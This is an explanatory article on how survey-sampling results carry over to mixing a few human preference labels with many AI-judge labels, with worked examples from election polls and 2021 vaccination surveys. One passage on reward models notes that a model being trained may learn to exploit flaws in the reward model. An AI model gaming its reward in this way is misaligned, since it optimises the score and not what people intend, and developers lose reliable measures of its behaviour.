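# What survey statistics teaches about combining a few human labels with many AI labels

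## Samples, labels and two kinds of error

Survey sampling is the branch of statistics that deals with learning about a whole population from data on part of it. The classical method is to draw that part at random. Over the past two decades, it has become cheap to collect much larger datasets that are not random samples, such as those from online volunteer panels and administrative records. Survey statisticians have learned a good deal about how such data mislead and how a small random sample can correct them. Developers of AI systems now have a similar problem. Language models can judge the quality of a hundred thousand texts for a modest sum, but developers can afford human judgments on only a few of them, and the models and people often disagree. Some of the survey results apply here almost unchanged, but others do not because the large dataset contains a different kind of error.

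### Standard error and bias

A *target population* is the full set of N people or items that an estimate should describe. In a *probability sample*, every member of that population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. In a *nonprobability sample*, members entered through some unknown process, such as volunteering. The usual formulas for estimates and margins of error require the chances of selection. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, point out that these are unavailable for a nonprobability sample.

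Suppose a city has one million adults, 40 percent of whom own a bicycle, and the council wants to estimate that percentage. It could ask 400 adults chosen at random, or it could put a poll on its website and count whoever answers. If bicycle owners are one and a half times as likely as other adults to answer a poll about bicycles, owners and non-owners will send in equal numbers of answers (40 × 1.5 = 60), and the website poll will come out at about 50 percent.

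If the council repeated either procedure many times, the estimates would vary. The *standard error* is their standard deviation. For a share p estimated from n answers, it is √(p(1−p)/n), so it falls as n grows. *Bias* is the gap between the average of the estimates and the true value. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value, and it equals the squared standard error plus the squared bias. A 95 percent *confidence interval* runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above. It contains the true value in 95 percent of repetitions, provided the bias is zero.

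| Source of answers | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 adults drawn at random | 40% | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 35% to 45% |
| 400 website volunteers | 50% | 10 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 45% to 55% |
| 40,000 website volunteers | 50% | 10 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 49.5% to 50.5% |

Increasing the number of volunteers a hundredfold cut the standard error by a factor of ten but left the bias unchanged. If anything, the council is worse off, because it now has a very narrow interval around the wrong number. A random sample of 24 adults would have the same root mean squared error as the 40,000 volunteers.

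*Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (Yang and Kim, 2020) gives the general version. For a simple random sample, the bias term is zero and all the error is variance, which shrinks as the sample grows. For a very large nonprobability sample, the variance is close to zero but the squared bias remains. The size of that bias depends on how much of the population the data cover and on the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between being in the data and the value measured. In the bicycle poll this correlation is only about 0.04. The council could not calculate it from the 40,000 answers, because it would also need answers from the people who did not take part.

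Real probability samples fall short of the ideal too. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (2024) contains separate essays by Bailey and Brick, who disagree about how much this matters. Bailey notes that prominent political polls often get answers from 1 or 2 percent of the people they contact at random, so the respondents are not a random sample. In one high-quality poll, the share of people with no more than a high-school education was 11 percentage points too low. Brick cites studies from 2000 onward that found little bias in probability samples despite low response rates, and still regards probability sampling as the standard method for describing large populations.

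### The wrong people and the wrong answers

Everyone in the website poll told the truth, but the poll suffers from *selection bias*, meaning that whether a person is in the data is related to what the council wants to measure. *Measurement error* is the difference between the recorded value and the true value for the same person or item, and it can ruin an estimate even when there is no selection.

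If every one of the million adults answers, but one non-owner in ten claims to own a bicycle, the 60,000 false claims raise the census figure to 46 percent. This is six points too high, even though there is no sampling error or selection bias. If 60,000 owners also forget their bicycles, the two sets of mistakes cancel, and the total is exactly right despite 120,000 wrong answers. So the number of individual errors does not determine the bias of the average. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in data from online platforms, follows the same textbook usage, in which an error is any gap between the obtained value and the true one, and bias is systematic error.

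The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Bailey and Brick describe research by Kennedy, Mercer and Lau on opt-in panels, whose members sign up online to answer surveys for rewards. The panels had too many young and Hispanic respondents. The researchers suspected that some members were giving false answers to qualify for more paid surveys, although self-selection was the more obvious explanation. In a follow-up study, more than 5 percent of respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Weighting such a panel by age would treat a measurement problem as a selection problem. The reverse mistake is also possible. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a contribution to a dispute over vaccination surveys, objects that the data defect correlation does not measure errors caused by a question's wording.

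### Where labels enter AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. For language models, much of this work relies on *preference labels*, records of which of two answers to the same request is better. Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labels take this form because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing one.

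*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey article for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of preferences. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the participant preferred the second answer. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical score. The standard assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 percent, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73 percent. Only differences in score matter, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

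The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. A common measure of the result is the win rate, the share of requests on which the new model's answer beats a reference answer. This is a population average, like the share of adults with a bicycle.

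Either people or a language model can do the comparing and the grading. An *AI label* is a model's judgement about an item, used in place of a human judgement, and an *AI judge* is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early large-scale use of AI labels in training. A model picked the better of two answers, guided by a list of written principles. In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, the developers replace the probability that a human prefers answer A with the probability that an AI does, and have to ask how close the two are.

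### Why human labels are scarce

People use AI labels mostly because they are cheaper than human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. Their synthetic comparisons cost about one cent each for a helpfulness task and two cents for summarisation, including the cost of generating the texts. They made 105,005 helpfulness comparisons for roughly $1,070; the same number from people would cost about $137,000. Simpler labels are cheaper from both humans and AI, but the gap stays wide. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, 3,800 human labels cost $316 and 3,800 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.10.

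Expert judgement costs even more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of legal work, and their time was worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. AI labels are not always cheap, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro, a premium model, costs $0.36 per example, close to the cost of the study's crowdworkers. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

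Human preference data also takes time to collect. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be wasted. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that has moved on to a new model has reason to buy more human data, but it can relabel overnight with an AI judge.

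### How far the correspondence with surveys goes

In the usual big survey, true answers come from a self-selected part of the population. In AI labelling, nearly every item has a substitute answer from the AI, and a few have true answers. The AI-labelled dataset is therefore much more like the census with false claims in it than the website poll. If an AI judge has labelled all N items, the average of its labels has no selection bias, however bad the labels are, so results about who is missing from a dataset do not apply directly to that average.

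In the city, the council could send inspectors to 400 randomly chosen homes to look for a bicycle, compare what they find with what those residents claimed, and correct the census by the average difference. The same method works for AI labels. People label a random sample of items, and the average gap between the human and AI labels supplies the correction. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, matches the vocabularies of the two fields. The machine-learning researcher's labelled dataset is the survey statistician's sample, the pool of unlabelled items is the finite population, and the prediction error is the *residual*, the human label minus the AI label. The average human label is unbiased but less precise than the average AI label, which may be biased. Survey statisticians have combined the two since the 1970s, in what they call the difference estimator.

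Survey researchers have also started to use AI predictions this way. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predicted answers for the people in a census-scale file and used a real probability survey to measure the prediction error. For averages, conventional predictive models improved the estimates about as much as interviewing 7 to 12 percent more people would have, and language models improved them somewhat less. The gain was modest, but it did not require unbiased predictions.

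Selection bias can return through the small human-labelled sample. Items are easier to sample at random than people, who can decline to take part, but labellers can still skip items. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could skip tasks outside their expertise. That rule was sensible for that study, but if labellers tend to skip the items that the AI gets wrong, the correction will be too small. The pool of items can also differ from the items the results are meant to describe. Mozer notes that the pool is often a convenience sample or a stream that changes over time. Even a perfect correction for last spring's requests may not apply to next year's.

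Neither collecting more AI labels nor asking the judge again helps with any of this. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling judge vote 32 times on each pair, in random order, and on helpfulness an average of 92 percent of the votes matched the majority, which is evidence of low noise. But a judge with a steady bias toward longer answers would be just as consistent. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists this bias among several known ones. Lambert's *Lecture 7* passes on a rule of thumb from practitioners that human preference data are high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic data are low-noise and high-bias.

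Survey statistics applies less well to training than to grading. Surveys and grading both estimate a number, such as a win rate, whereas a reward model is used to train another model. Liu and colleagues warn that this optimisation can concentrate on exactly the answers where the scores are wrong. An error that hardly changes the average may therefore matter a great deal.

Calling the human labels "true" is a convention. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats them as noisy measurements of an underlying truth, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. The noise can be large. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60 percent, where coin-flipping would give about half. On helpfulness they agreed on 80 percent. The samples are small, but they make it hard to regard any single human label as the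 right answer. For the correction to work, careful human labels must be right on average.

AI labelling involves two populations, the items and the people whose judgement defines a correct label. A random sample of items represents the first but not the second. If the same three contractors label every sampled item, the correction makes the AI labels match their judgement more closely. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that anyone who wants a dataset to reflect a range of beliefs must first name the population that holds them, and may then need dozens or hundreds of labellers per item. One project it cites collected toxicity labels from 641 people for 15 examples.

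## Election surveys of 2016 and 2024: how a small selection bias outweighs a large sample

In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million answers to a mailed questionnaire about the coming US presidential election and predicted the wrong winner. George Gallup correctly predicted Franklin Roosevelt's victory from 50,000 answers, as *Why Do Polls Fail?* (2021) recounts. The usual lesson is that a large sample can still be a bad one, but this is little help with datasets that cover most of a population, which were rare in 1936 and are now common. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) started from an agency's question about whether to trust a survey of 5 percent of a population or an administrative file covering 80 percent. The answer depends on how far from random the file is, and Meng derived a formula that quantifies this dependence.

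### An exact formula for the error

The target population has N people, numbered from 1 to N. X_j is the value of interest for person j, for example 1 if that person supports a certain candidate and 0 if not. R_j is 1 if person j is in the data and 0 otherwise. The data contain n people, a fraction f = n/N of the population.

The sample mean is the sum of R_j X_j divided by n. Dividing top and bottom by N turns it into mean(RX)/f, where the mean runs over the whole population. Its error is therefore

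mean(RX)/f − mean(X) = [mean(RX) − f × mean(X)] / f

Since f is the population mean of R, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and X. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. Write ρ for the correlation between R and X, which is the data defect correlation, and σ for the standard deviation of X. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Substituting gives

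error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

We can check the formula against the bicycle poll. Of the city's one million adults, 40,000 answered, and half of those owned a bicycle, compared with 40 percent of all adults in the city. So mean(RX) is 0.02, f × mean(X) is 0.016, and the covariance is 0.004. Dividing by f = 0.04 gives the error of 10 percentage points. The factored version also gives 0.0417 × 4.90 × 0.490 = 0.10.

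Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The quantity factor is about 10 when the data cover 1 percent of the population, 1 when they cover half, and 0 when they cover everyone. The difficulty factor is at most 0.5 for a percentage. An analyst usually knows these two factors fairly well, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the quality factor, ρ.

Nothing in the derivation is random, and it involves no model of why people respond. It is algebra, and it holds for any single dataset. Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, traces the covariance step back to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross, and spells out the two things the identity does need. Everyone in the data must belong to the target population, and the recorded values must be true. The second condition matters a great deal for AI labels. In the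 bicycle census with false claims, f was 1, so the identity gives an error of zero, yet the count was six points too high. (The identity does apply to a human-labelled subset of items if X is the residual.)

Values of ρ look tiny next to the correlations most people are used to. If the population is evenly split and the data cover 1 percent of it, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1, which it reaches only if every respondent supports the same candidate. A correlation of 0.005 is a twentieth of that maximum.

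### Random sampling and the law of large populations

How small does ρ have to be? For a simple random sample, the textbook variance of the sample mean is (1−f)/n × σ² × N/(N−1). By the identity, the mean squared error is also the average of ρ² times (1−f)/f × σ². Setting the two equal, almost everything cancels:

average of ρ² = 1/(N−1)

A random draw gives a correlation that is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size. The US had about 231.6 million eligible voters in 2016, which makes 1/√N about 0.000066. The 1/√N result doesn't depend on the sample size or the question, which is why a random sample of a thousand people works about as well for a country as for a town. Meng remarks that it would take a miracle to get a correlation that small when people decide for themselves whether to respond.

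Dividing the actual error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives √(N−1) × ρ. If ρ doesn't shrink as the population grows, this ratio grows with √N, which Meng calls the *law of large populations*. With a ρ of 0.005, the error would be about 19 standard errors in California, where about 14 million people voted in 2016, and about 6 in Oklahoma, where 1.4 million did.

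The law assumes the same ρ in both states. If the data also cover the same fraction of each state, the error in percentage points is identical. California has ten times as many respondents, so its standard error is smaller and the same error is a larger multiple of it. The law therefore doesn't imply that large populations are harder to survey. But suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each state, and one candidate's supporters are 10 percent less likely to respond in both. The bias in points and the standard error will be the same in both states, and ρ will be smaller in California by just enough to cancel the √N. So the law is a warning about datasets that grow with the population, such as platform records, and is of little relevance to polls of a fixed size.

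The same comparison gives the *bias-adjusted effective sample size*. A simple random sample of size n_eff has a mean squared error of about σ²/n_eff. Equating that with ρ² × (1−f)/f × σ² gives

n_eff ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

The formula depends on the fraction of the population covered, not the number of people. With ρ = 0.05, data on half the eligible voters in the US, about 115 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of 400. Because ρ is squared in the formula, cutting it by a fifth raises the effective sample size by 56 percent. Survey reports often give a different "effective sample size" that accounts only for the precision lost through unequal weights. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that this older measure ignores any remaining selection bias.

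### What 2.3 million responses were worth in 2016

In the weeks before the 2016 election, news organisations published as many as 50 polls in a day. Meng made a rough guess that all of them together might have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that support for Donald Trump was evenly split, and that 0.95 percent of Trump supporters responded, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. This gap of a tenth of a percentage point makes ρ about −0.005. The error in Trump's share is then

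−0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

or 2.5 points too low. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the effective sample size is about 400, and more than 99.98 percent of the sample has gone.

An analyst who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, compared with about 5 points for 400 people. The true value would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate, far outside any interval the analyst would plausibly report.

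These numbers are sensitive to the assumed gap. If it were ten times smaller (0.995 against 1.005 percent), the effective size would be 40,000 and the margin of error half a point. That would be a good poll, but it would still waste 98 percent of the responses. If the target population is the 137 million people who voted, and all the respondents were among them, coverage rises to 1.7 percent and the original gap gives an effective size of 1,156. Meng also assumed that nobody lied, changed their mind or answered two polls, and that the pollsters took a plain average, although they did not take one. *Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022) describes the benchmark as about 400 randomly chosen voters who all respond, fully and truthfully. No pollster can get such a sample, so the comparison does not show that an ordinary poll of 400 is as good as all the responses combined.

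Meng calls this danger the *big data paradox*: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The bicycle poll with 40,000 volunteers was an example. A small biased sample is less dangerous because its interval is wide. If a poll on an evenly split question has a bias of 2.5 points, a nominal 95 percent interval from 1,000 respondents would still contain the true value about 65 percent of the time. With 10,000 respondents, it would do so in about one poll in a thousand. Selection bias could go fairly unnoticed in conventional polls because their random error is about as large as the bias.

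### Where the correlation of −0.005 came from

As in the bicycle poll, nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. If the responses were enough to estimate ρ, an analyst could use the identity to calculate the error, subtract it, and recover the truth from any biased dataset. Kawano and colleagues also note that ρ has to come from additional information or modelling assumptions.

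Elections supply the missing information after the event. Once officials have counted the votes, the error is known, and dividing it by the other two factors gives ρ. Meng did this for each state and Washington DC with the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people run by the polling company YouGov. Most of the respondents came from opt-in panels, and YouGov had matched them to a sample that resembled the adult population. Meng used unweighted averages because the aim was to measure the selection in the raw data. (Weighted averages obey a similar identity, in which ρ measures the selection that remains after weighting.)

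Because the survey covered adults and the election result covers only voters, Meng tried three versions of the data: all respondents, respondents weighted by whether they intended to vote, and the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. All three showed a similar general pattern, and the main results use the confirmed voters.

The 51 correlations for Trump were almost all negative and centred near −0.005, while those for Hillary Clinton centred near zero. Respondents could also be undecided or support a third candidate, so the survey could underestimate Trump's support without overestimating Clinton's.

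Meng then checked whether the data followed the law of large populations. A plot of log relative error against the log of the number of voters should have a slope of 0.5 if ρ is the same everywhere, and about zero if there is no systematic selection. The estimated slope was 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The nominal 95 percent intervals for Trump's share missed the result everywhere except Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, which all have few voters.

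The errors in Clinton's figures averaged zero because the survey overestimated her in Republican states and underestimated her in Democratic ones. Her intervals contained the result in only 26 of 51 cases, when about 48 should have.

The confirmed voters in this survey were only about 0.026 percent of the electorate, a much smaller share than the 2.3 million responses in the example. At that coverage the quantity factor is about 62, so a correlation of −0.005 put the raw figure for Trump roughly 15 points too low. In the example, the same correlation causes an error of 2.5 points. The effective size of 400 is therefore correct only if ρ stays the same when coverage rises almost fortyfold. If Trump supporters were instead less willing to respond by the same proportion at any coverage, the error would stay at 15 points, and the 2.3 million raw responses would be about as accurate as a random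 sample of ten people.

Published polls did much better than that, since pollsters weight their data. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), polls in the last two weeks of the 2016 campaign overstated Democratic margins by an average of 3.1 points across all offices. That is about 1.6 points on a candidate's share. An unlimited number of polls with that bias would be about as accurate as a random sample of 1,000 people. So 400 is a reasonable order of magnitude for real polls in 2016, even though the argument for it is shaky.

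### A 1 percent survey or an 80 percent file

In 2015, the statistician Thomas Louis asked which is more trustworthy, a survey of 1 percent of the population with a 60 percent response rate or a self-reported administrative dataset covering 80 percent. This is a harder version of the agency's question because both sources have selection bias.

The survey has data on 0.6 percent of the population, so its quantity factor is √(0.994/0.006), or about 12.9. The file's is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. The ratio is about 26 and σ is the same for both, so the file has the smaller error as long as its ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. If people skip the survey for much the same reasons that they are missing from the file, the two correlations should be similar, and the file's error should be much smaller.

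Meng also considered a case where non-response does much less damage to the survey. For a population the size of the US electorate, a perfect random sample would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.000052. Meng supposed that non-response multiplies this by five, to 0.00026. The file is then more accurate than the survey if its correlation is below 26 × 0.00026, or about 0.0068. Every state-level correlation in the 2016 survey was smaller than that, so Meng would still trust the file. If the file covered only half the population, however, the threshold would fall to 0.0034, and many of the correlations for Trump were larger.

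In percentage points, for an evenly split question, the comparison looks like this:

| Data | Population recorded | Correlation | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% survey, 60% response | 0.6% | 0.00026 | 0.17 |
| Administrative file | 80% | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Administrative file | 50% | 0.005 | 0.25 |

All three errors are tiny, which is a sign that the assumptions are generous. The survey has 1.4 million respondents and hardly any non-response bias. The file is also nearly perfect. At 80 percent coverage, a correlation of 0.005 means that it contains 79.8 percent of one group and 80.2 percent of the other. If it contained 75 percent of one and 85 percent of the other, ρ would be 0.125, the error would be about 3 points, and the survey would be clearly more accurate. A correlation borrowed from an opt-in survey with very low coverage is weak evidence that an administrative file covers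 both groups so evenly. The useful part of Meng's answer is the factor of 26, which depends only on coverage. Anyone applying it needs separate evidence about the two correlations.

### The 2024 election

If the pattern of 2016 is stable, pollsters can use it to correct later polls. Isakov and Kuriwaki (2020), in *Towards Principled Unskewing*, tried this on polls from 12 battleground states in the 2020 election. They assumed that non-response among Trump supporters was as bad as in 2016, that weighting had not improved much, and that turnout would be similar. In the median state, their models moved Trump's share of the two-party vote up by one point and doubled the uncertainty. This correction was in the right direction, but one point of share is only two points of margin, and AAPOR found that polls that year overstated Democratic margins by 4.6 points on average.

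Chooi (2026) repeated Meng's analysis for 2024 in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*. The data came from the same survey, now called the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 adults before and after the election. The survey team drew people at random from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then matched each one to the YouGov panel member most similar in characteristics such as gender and race. The matched sample should resemble the adult population on those characteristics, and Chooi measured how much selection on voting preference remained. Chooi left out the survey's final weights because they use the election result and would automatically remove the error.

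Trump supporters were again underrepresented in 2024. The average correlation for Trump was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after adjustment for turnout, including among confirmed voters. The adjusted figure was a third smaller in magnitude than the −0.0045 that Chooi quotes for 2016, but the errors were still large. For confirmed voters, the root mean squared error in Trump's share across states was 12 points, not far below the 14 or 15 that the 2016 correlation implies. For Kamala Harris, the correlation was near zero among all respondents but 0.0013 after the turnout adjustment, so her supporters were somewhat overrepresented among voters.

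The law of large populations held up less well. The slope for Trump was again close to 0.5 among all respondents and likely voters, but not among confirmed voters, the group Meng had used in 2016. The largest states still had the largest errors relative to their nominal precision, with errors of more than ten standard errors in California and Texas. The intervals for Vermont and Wyoming contained the result.

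Chooi also calculated effective sample sizes for Trump's share, using all respondents:

| State | Respondents | Votes cast | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,222 | 11,380,105 | 19 |
| California | 4,035 | 15,862,536 | 13 |
| Pennsylvania | 2,503 | 7,034,206 | 18 |
| West Virginia | 403 | 762,390 | 27 |
| Wyoming | 88 | 266,353 | 17 |
| Vermont | 85 | 366,389 | 12 |

West Virginia has the highest effective sample size in the country, at 27, and Vermont the lowest, at 12. Texas had almost 50 times as many respondents as Wyoming but about the same effective size. This similarity is built into the calculation. The figures match what the formula gives if every state has the same correlation of −0.0044, so they differ only because the survey covered a different fraction of voters in each state, and they don't show that the Wyoming sample was as bad as the Texas one. The figures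 are far below Meng's 400 because the survey covered around 0.03 percent of voters in each state, rather than the 1 percent behind Meng's figure.

Some of the error may not come from selection. About 13 percent of respondents said they were not sure, would not vote or preferred someone else, and they stayed in the denominator of the raw shares, which lowers the figures for both main candidates. This exaggerates the shortage of Trump supporters and hides part of the surplus of Harris supporters. If an undecided respondent went on to vote for Trump, the data held the wrong value for that person. This is measurement error, but the calculation includes it in ρ. When Chooi gave all the "not sure" answers to Trump, the survey still underestimated him in every state, so indecision explains only part of the gap. This check cannot rule out that some Trump supporters named another candidate.

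Collecting enough responses to make up for the bias would be very expensive. Chooi estimates that the survey would need about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania, more than twice its national total, to reach an effective sample size of 1,000 there, even if ρ got no worse. Subtracting the error that the 2016 correlation predicts requires no new responses. It reduced the root mean squared error for Trump's share from 13 points to 5, compared with 9 points using the survey's own post-election weights. This worked because the correlations in the two years happened to be similar, and Chooi warns that a change in behaviour or in the survey's methods could stop it from working.

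AAPOR examined 611 published polls from the final two weeks of the 2024 campaign and found an average absolute error of 3.3 points on the margin, down from 5.2 in 2016 and 5.3 in 2020. The polls overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points on average, and this was the third presidential election in a row in which they erred in that direction. Among other problems, AAPOR found that the polls under-represented Republicans in Republican-leaning areas compared with Democrats in the same areas. Matching a sample to the population on demographics does little to correct this, because people who respond and people who don't can have the same demographics but vote differently.

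In the midterm elections in between, polls overstated Democratic margins by only 0.1 points in 2018 and overstated Republican margins by 0.6 points in 2022. A pollster who had applied the 2016 correction in either year would probably have made the estimates worse.

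## The 2021 US vaccination surveys and the dispute over their worth

In the spring of 2021, several surveys asked people in the US whether they had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a running count of adults who had, so the surveys' errors could be measured every week. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three of these surveys with the official count and found that the two largest were the furthest from it. The team behind the largest survey agreed that its estimates were too high, but argued that the data were still good for their intended purposes.

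### Three surveys and an official count

All three surveys used random sampling. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran its survey with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its active adult users each day. The Census Bureau drew households at random for its Household Pulse Survey, but only from the roughly 81 percent for which it had a mobile number or email address. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos surveyed members of an Ipsos panel. Ipsos had recruited the panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them.

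| Survey | Share of invited people who answer | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 1% | 250,000 a week | 17 (14 to 20) |
| Census Household Pulse | 6–8% | 75,000 per two-week wave | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 50% | 1,000 a wave | 4 (1 to 7) |

The ranges in brackets allow for errors in the CDC's count. States reported some vaccinations late, and in April 2021 these reports raised the CDC's initial figures by 5 to 6 percent over about 40 days. Bradley and colleagues used the figures as they stood on 26 May, after most of these corrections, and tested what would change if the count were still 5 or 10 percent off. A 5 percent error in a 60 percent vaccination rate is 3 percentage points, which gives the range of 14 to 20. The Facebook survey could be right only if the CDC had missed more than a fifth of all vaccinated adults.

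The big surveys also reported narrow intervals around wrong estimates. For the week ending 27 March, the Facebook survey put uptake at 52.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 52.6 to 53.1. The CDC's figure did not reach 50 percent until 12 April. The Axios–Ipsos intervals were several points wide and contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, about as often as expected. But a small sample did not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two missed the benchmark.

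The Facebook sample had too many educated people. Adults with no more than a high-school education make up 39 percent of the population, but they were only 21 percent of the sample even after weighting, because the weights did not take education into account. Weighting by education would have lowered the late-March estimate by about 4 points, but the error was about 13 points. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also weighted one Axios–Ipsos wave by only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. This raised the panel's overestimate from 1 point to 2, at a time when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. Most of the difference between the surveys therefore came from who answered, or how they answered, rather than from the choice of weights.

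### An effective sample size below ten

An earlier version of the study, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), *Are We There Yet?*, has the inputs for an effective-sample-size calculation. By 26 April, the Facebook survey's estimate was 73 percent and the CDC's figure was 57 percent, so the error was 16 points. Setting the squared error equal to σ²/n_eff, as in the election example, gives

n_eff ≈ σ² / error² = (0.57 × 0.43) / 0.16² ≈ 9.6

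This agrees with the published result of fewer than 10 in April. The answer rises to 14 if the CDC's count was 5 percent too low, and to 22 if it was 10 percent too low.

This calculation does not use the sample size of 250,000. A longer calculation using the data defect correlation gives the same answer. Unequal weights reduce the precision of the 250,000 responses to that of about 170,000, which is 0.066 percent of the 255 million adults in the US. The quantity factor is then about 39, and the correlation is 0.16/(39 × 0.495), or 0.0083. With this correlation, the formula for n_eff gives 9.6, because the sample size enters twice and cancels.

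The effective sample size is therefore the error expressed in different units, and it does not show what caused the error. For a small survey, it also depends heavily on chance. The Axios–Ipsos error of 4.2 points in mid-May corresponds to an effective sample size of about 135, but a wave that happened to match the CDC's figure exactly would have an infinite effective sample size.

### Where a sample stops being random

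For the Household Pulse survey, the Census Bureau had contact details for 116 million of the country's 144 million households. It invited about one million adults at random, and 75,000 responded. Random selection does not remove bias already present in the contact list, so it matters at which stage people's behaviour or circumstances first affect who remains in the sample.

Bradley and colleagues apply the law of large populations, by which a correlation ρ produces an error of √N × ρ standard errors. They take N to be the number of people still in the process when selection stops being random. If households without contact details differ from the rest, N is all 255 million adults, and √N is about 16,000. If those households are typical and bias enters only when people decide whether to answer, N is the one million people invited, and √N is 1,000. Axios–Ipsos needs to invite only about 2,000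 panel members to get 1,000 answers, so N could be as low as 2,000 and √N about 45. A correlation of 0.005 would cause an error of 80 standard errors in the first case, 5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. An early failure of random selection is the most dangerous because even a tiny correlation is then multiplied by the square root of the whole population.

This is a worst case, and it does not identify which stage caused the error in 2021. Leaving people out shifts an average by the share left out times the gap between those included and those left out. For missing contact details to explain a 14-point error, the fifth of households without them would have needed a vaccination rate about 70 points below everyone else's, or roughly 4 percent against 74 percent, which is not believable. Non-response could explain the error far more easily, because when 93 percent of the people invited don't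 answer, a gap of 15 points between those who answer and those who don't is enough.

The figure of 2,000 for Axios–Ipsos is also a best case, since it does not account for everyone who declined to join the panel.

### The designers' reply

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon, replied to the second version of the preprint in *Big data, big problems* in early September 2021. According to that version, from the end of August, 250,000 biased responses held no more usable information than a random sample of 20 people.

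Their main objection was that this judged the survey by a task it was not designed for. The Delphi Group, which had a background in forecasting influenza, launched the survey in April 2020 to spot local outbreaks early. It wanted tens of thousands of responses a day so that a sudden rise in symptoms in one city or county would be visible within days. Even with a perfect sample, symptoms could not have shown how many people had COVID-19, because many infections cause no symptoms and other illnesses cause similar ones. But a sudden rise still shows up if the error stays the same from week to week, and analysts had already been advised in 2020 to concentrate on changes over time. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community closely tracked the case counts that states reported, although the relationship weakened in the winter of 2020–21. Several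 forecasting teams used the data.

The preprint had also questioned whether the survey could compare states. On 27 March, the rank correlation between the survey's ordering of states by vaccination rate and the CDC's was only 0.26. (This is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of states that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.26 means that about 63 percent of pairs agreed.)

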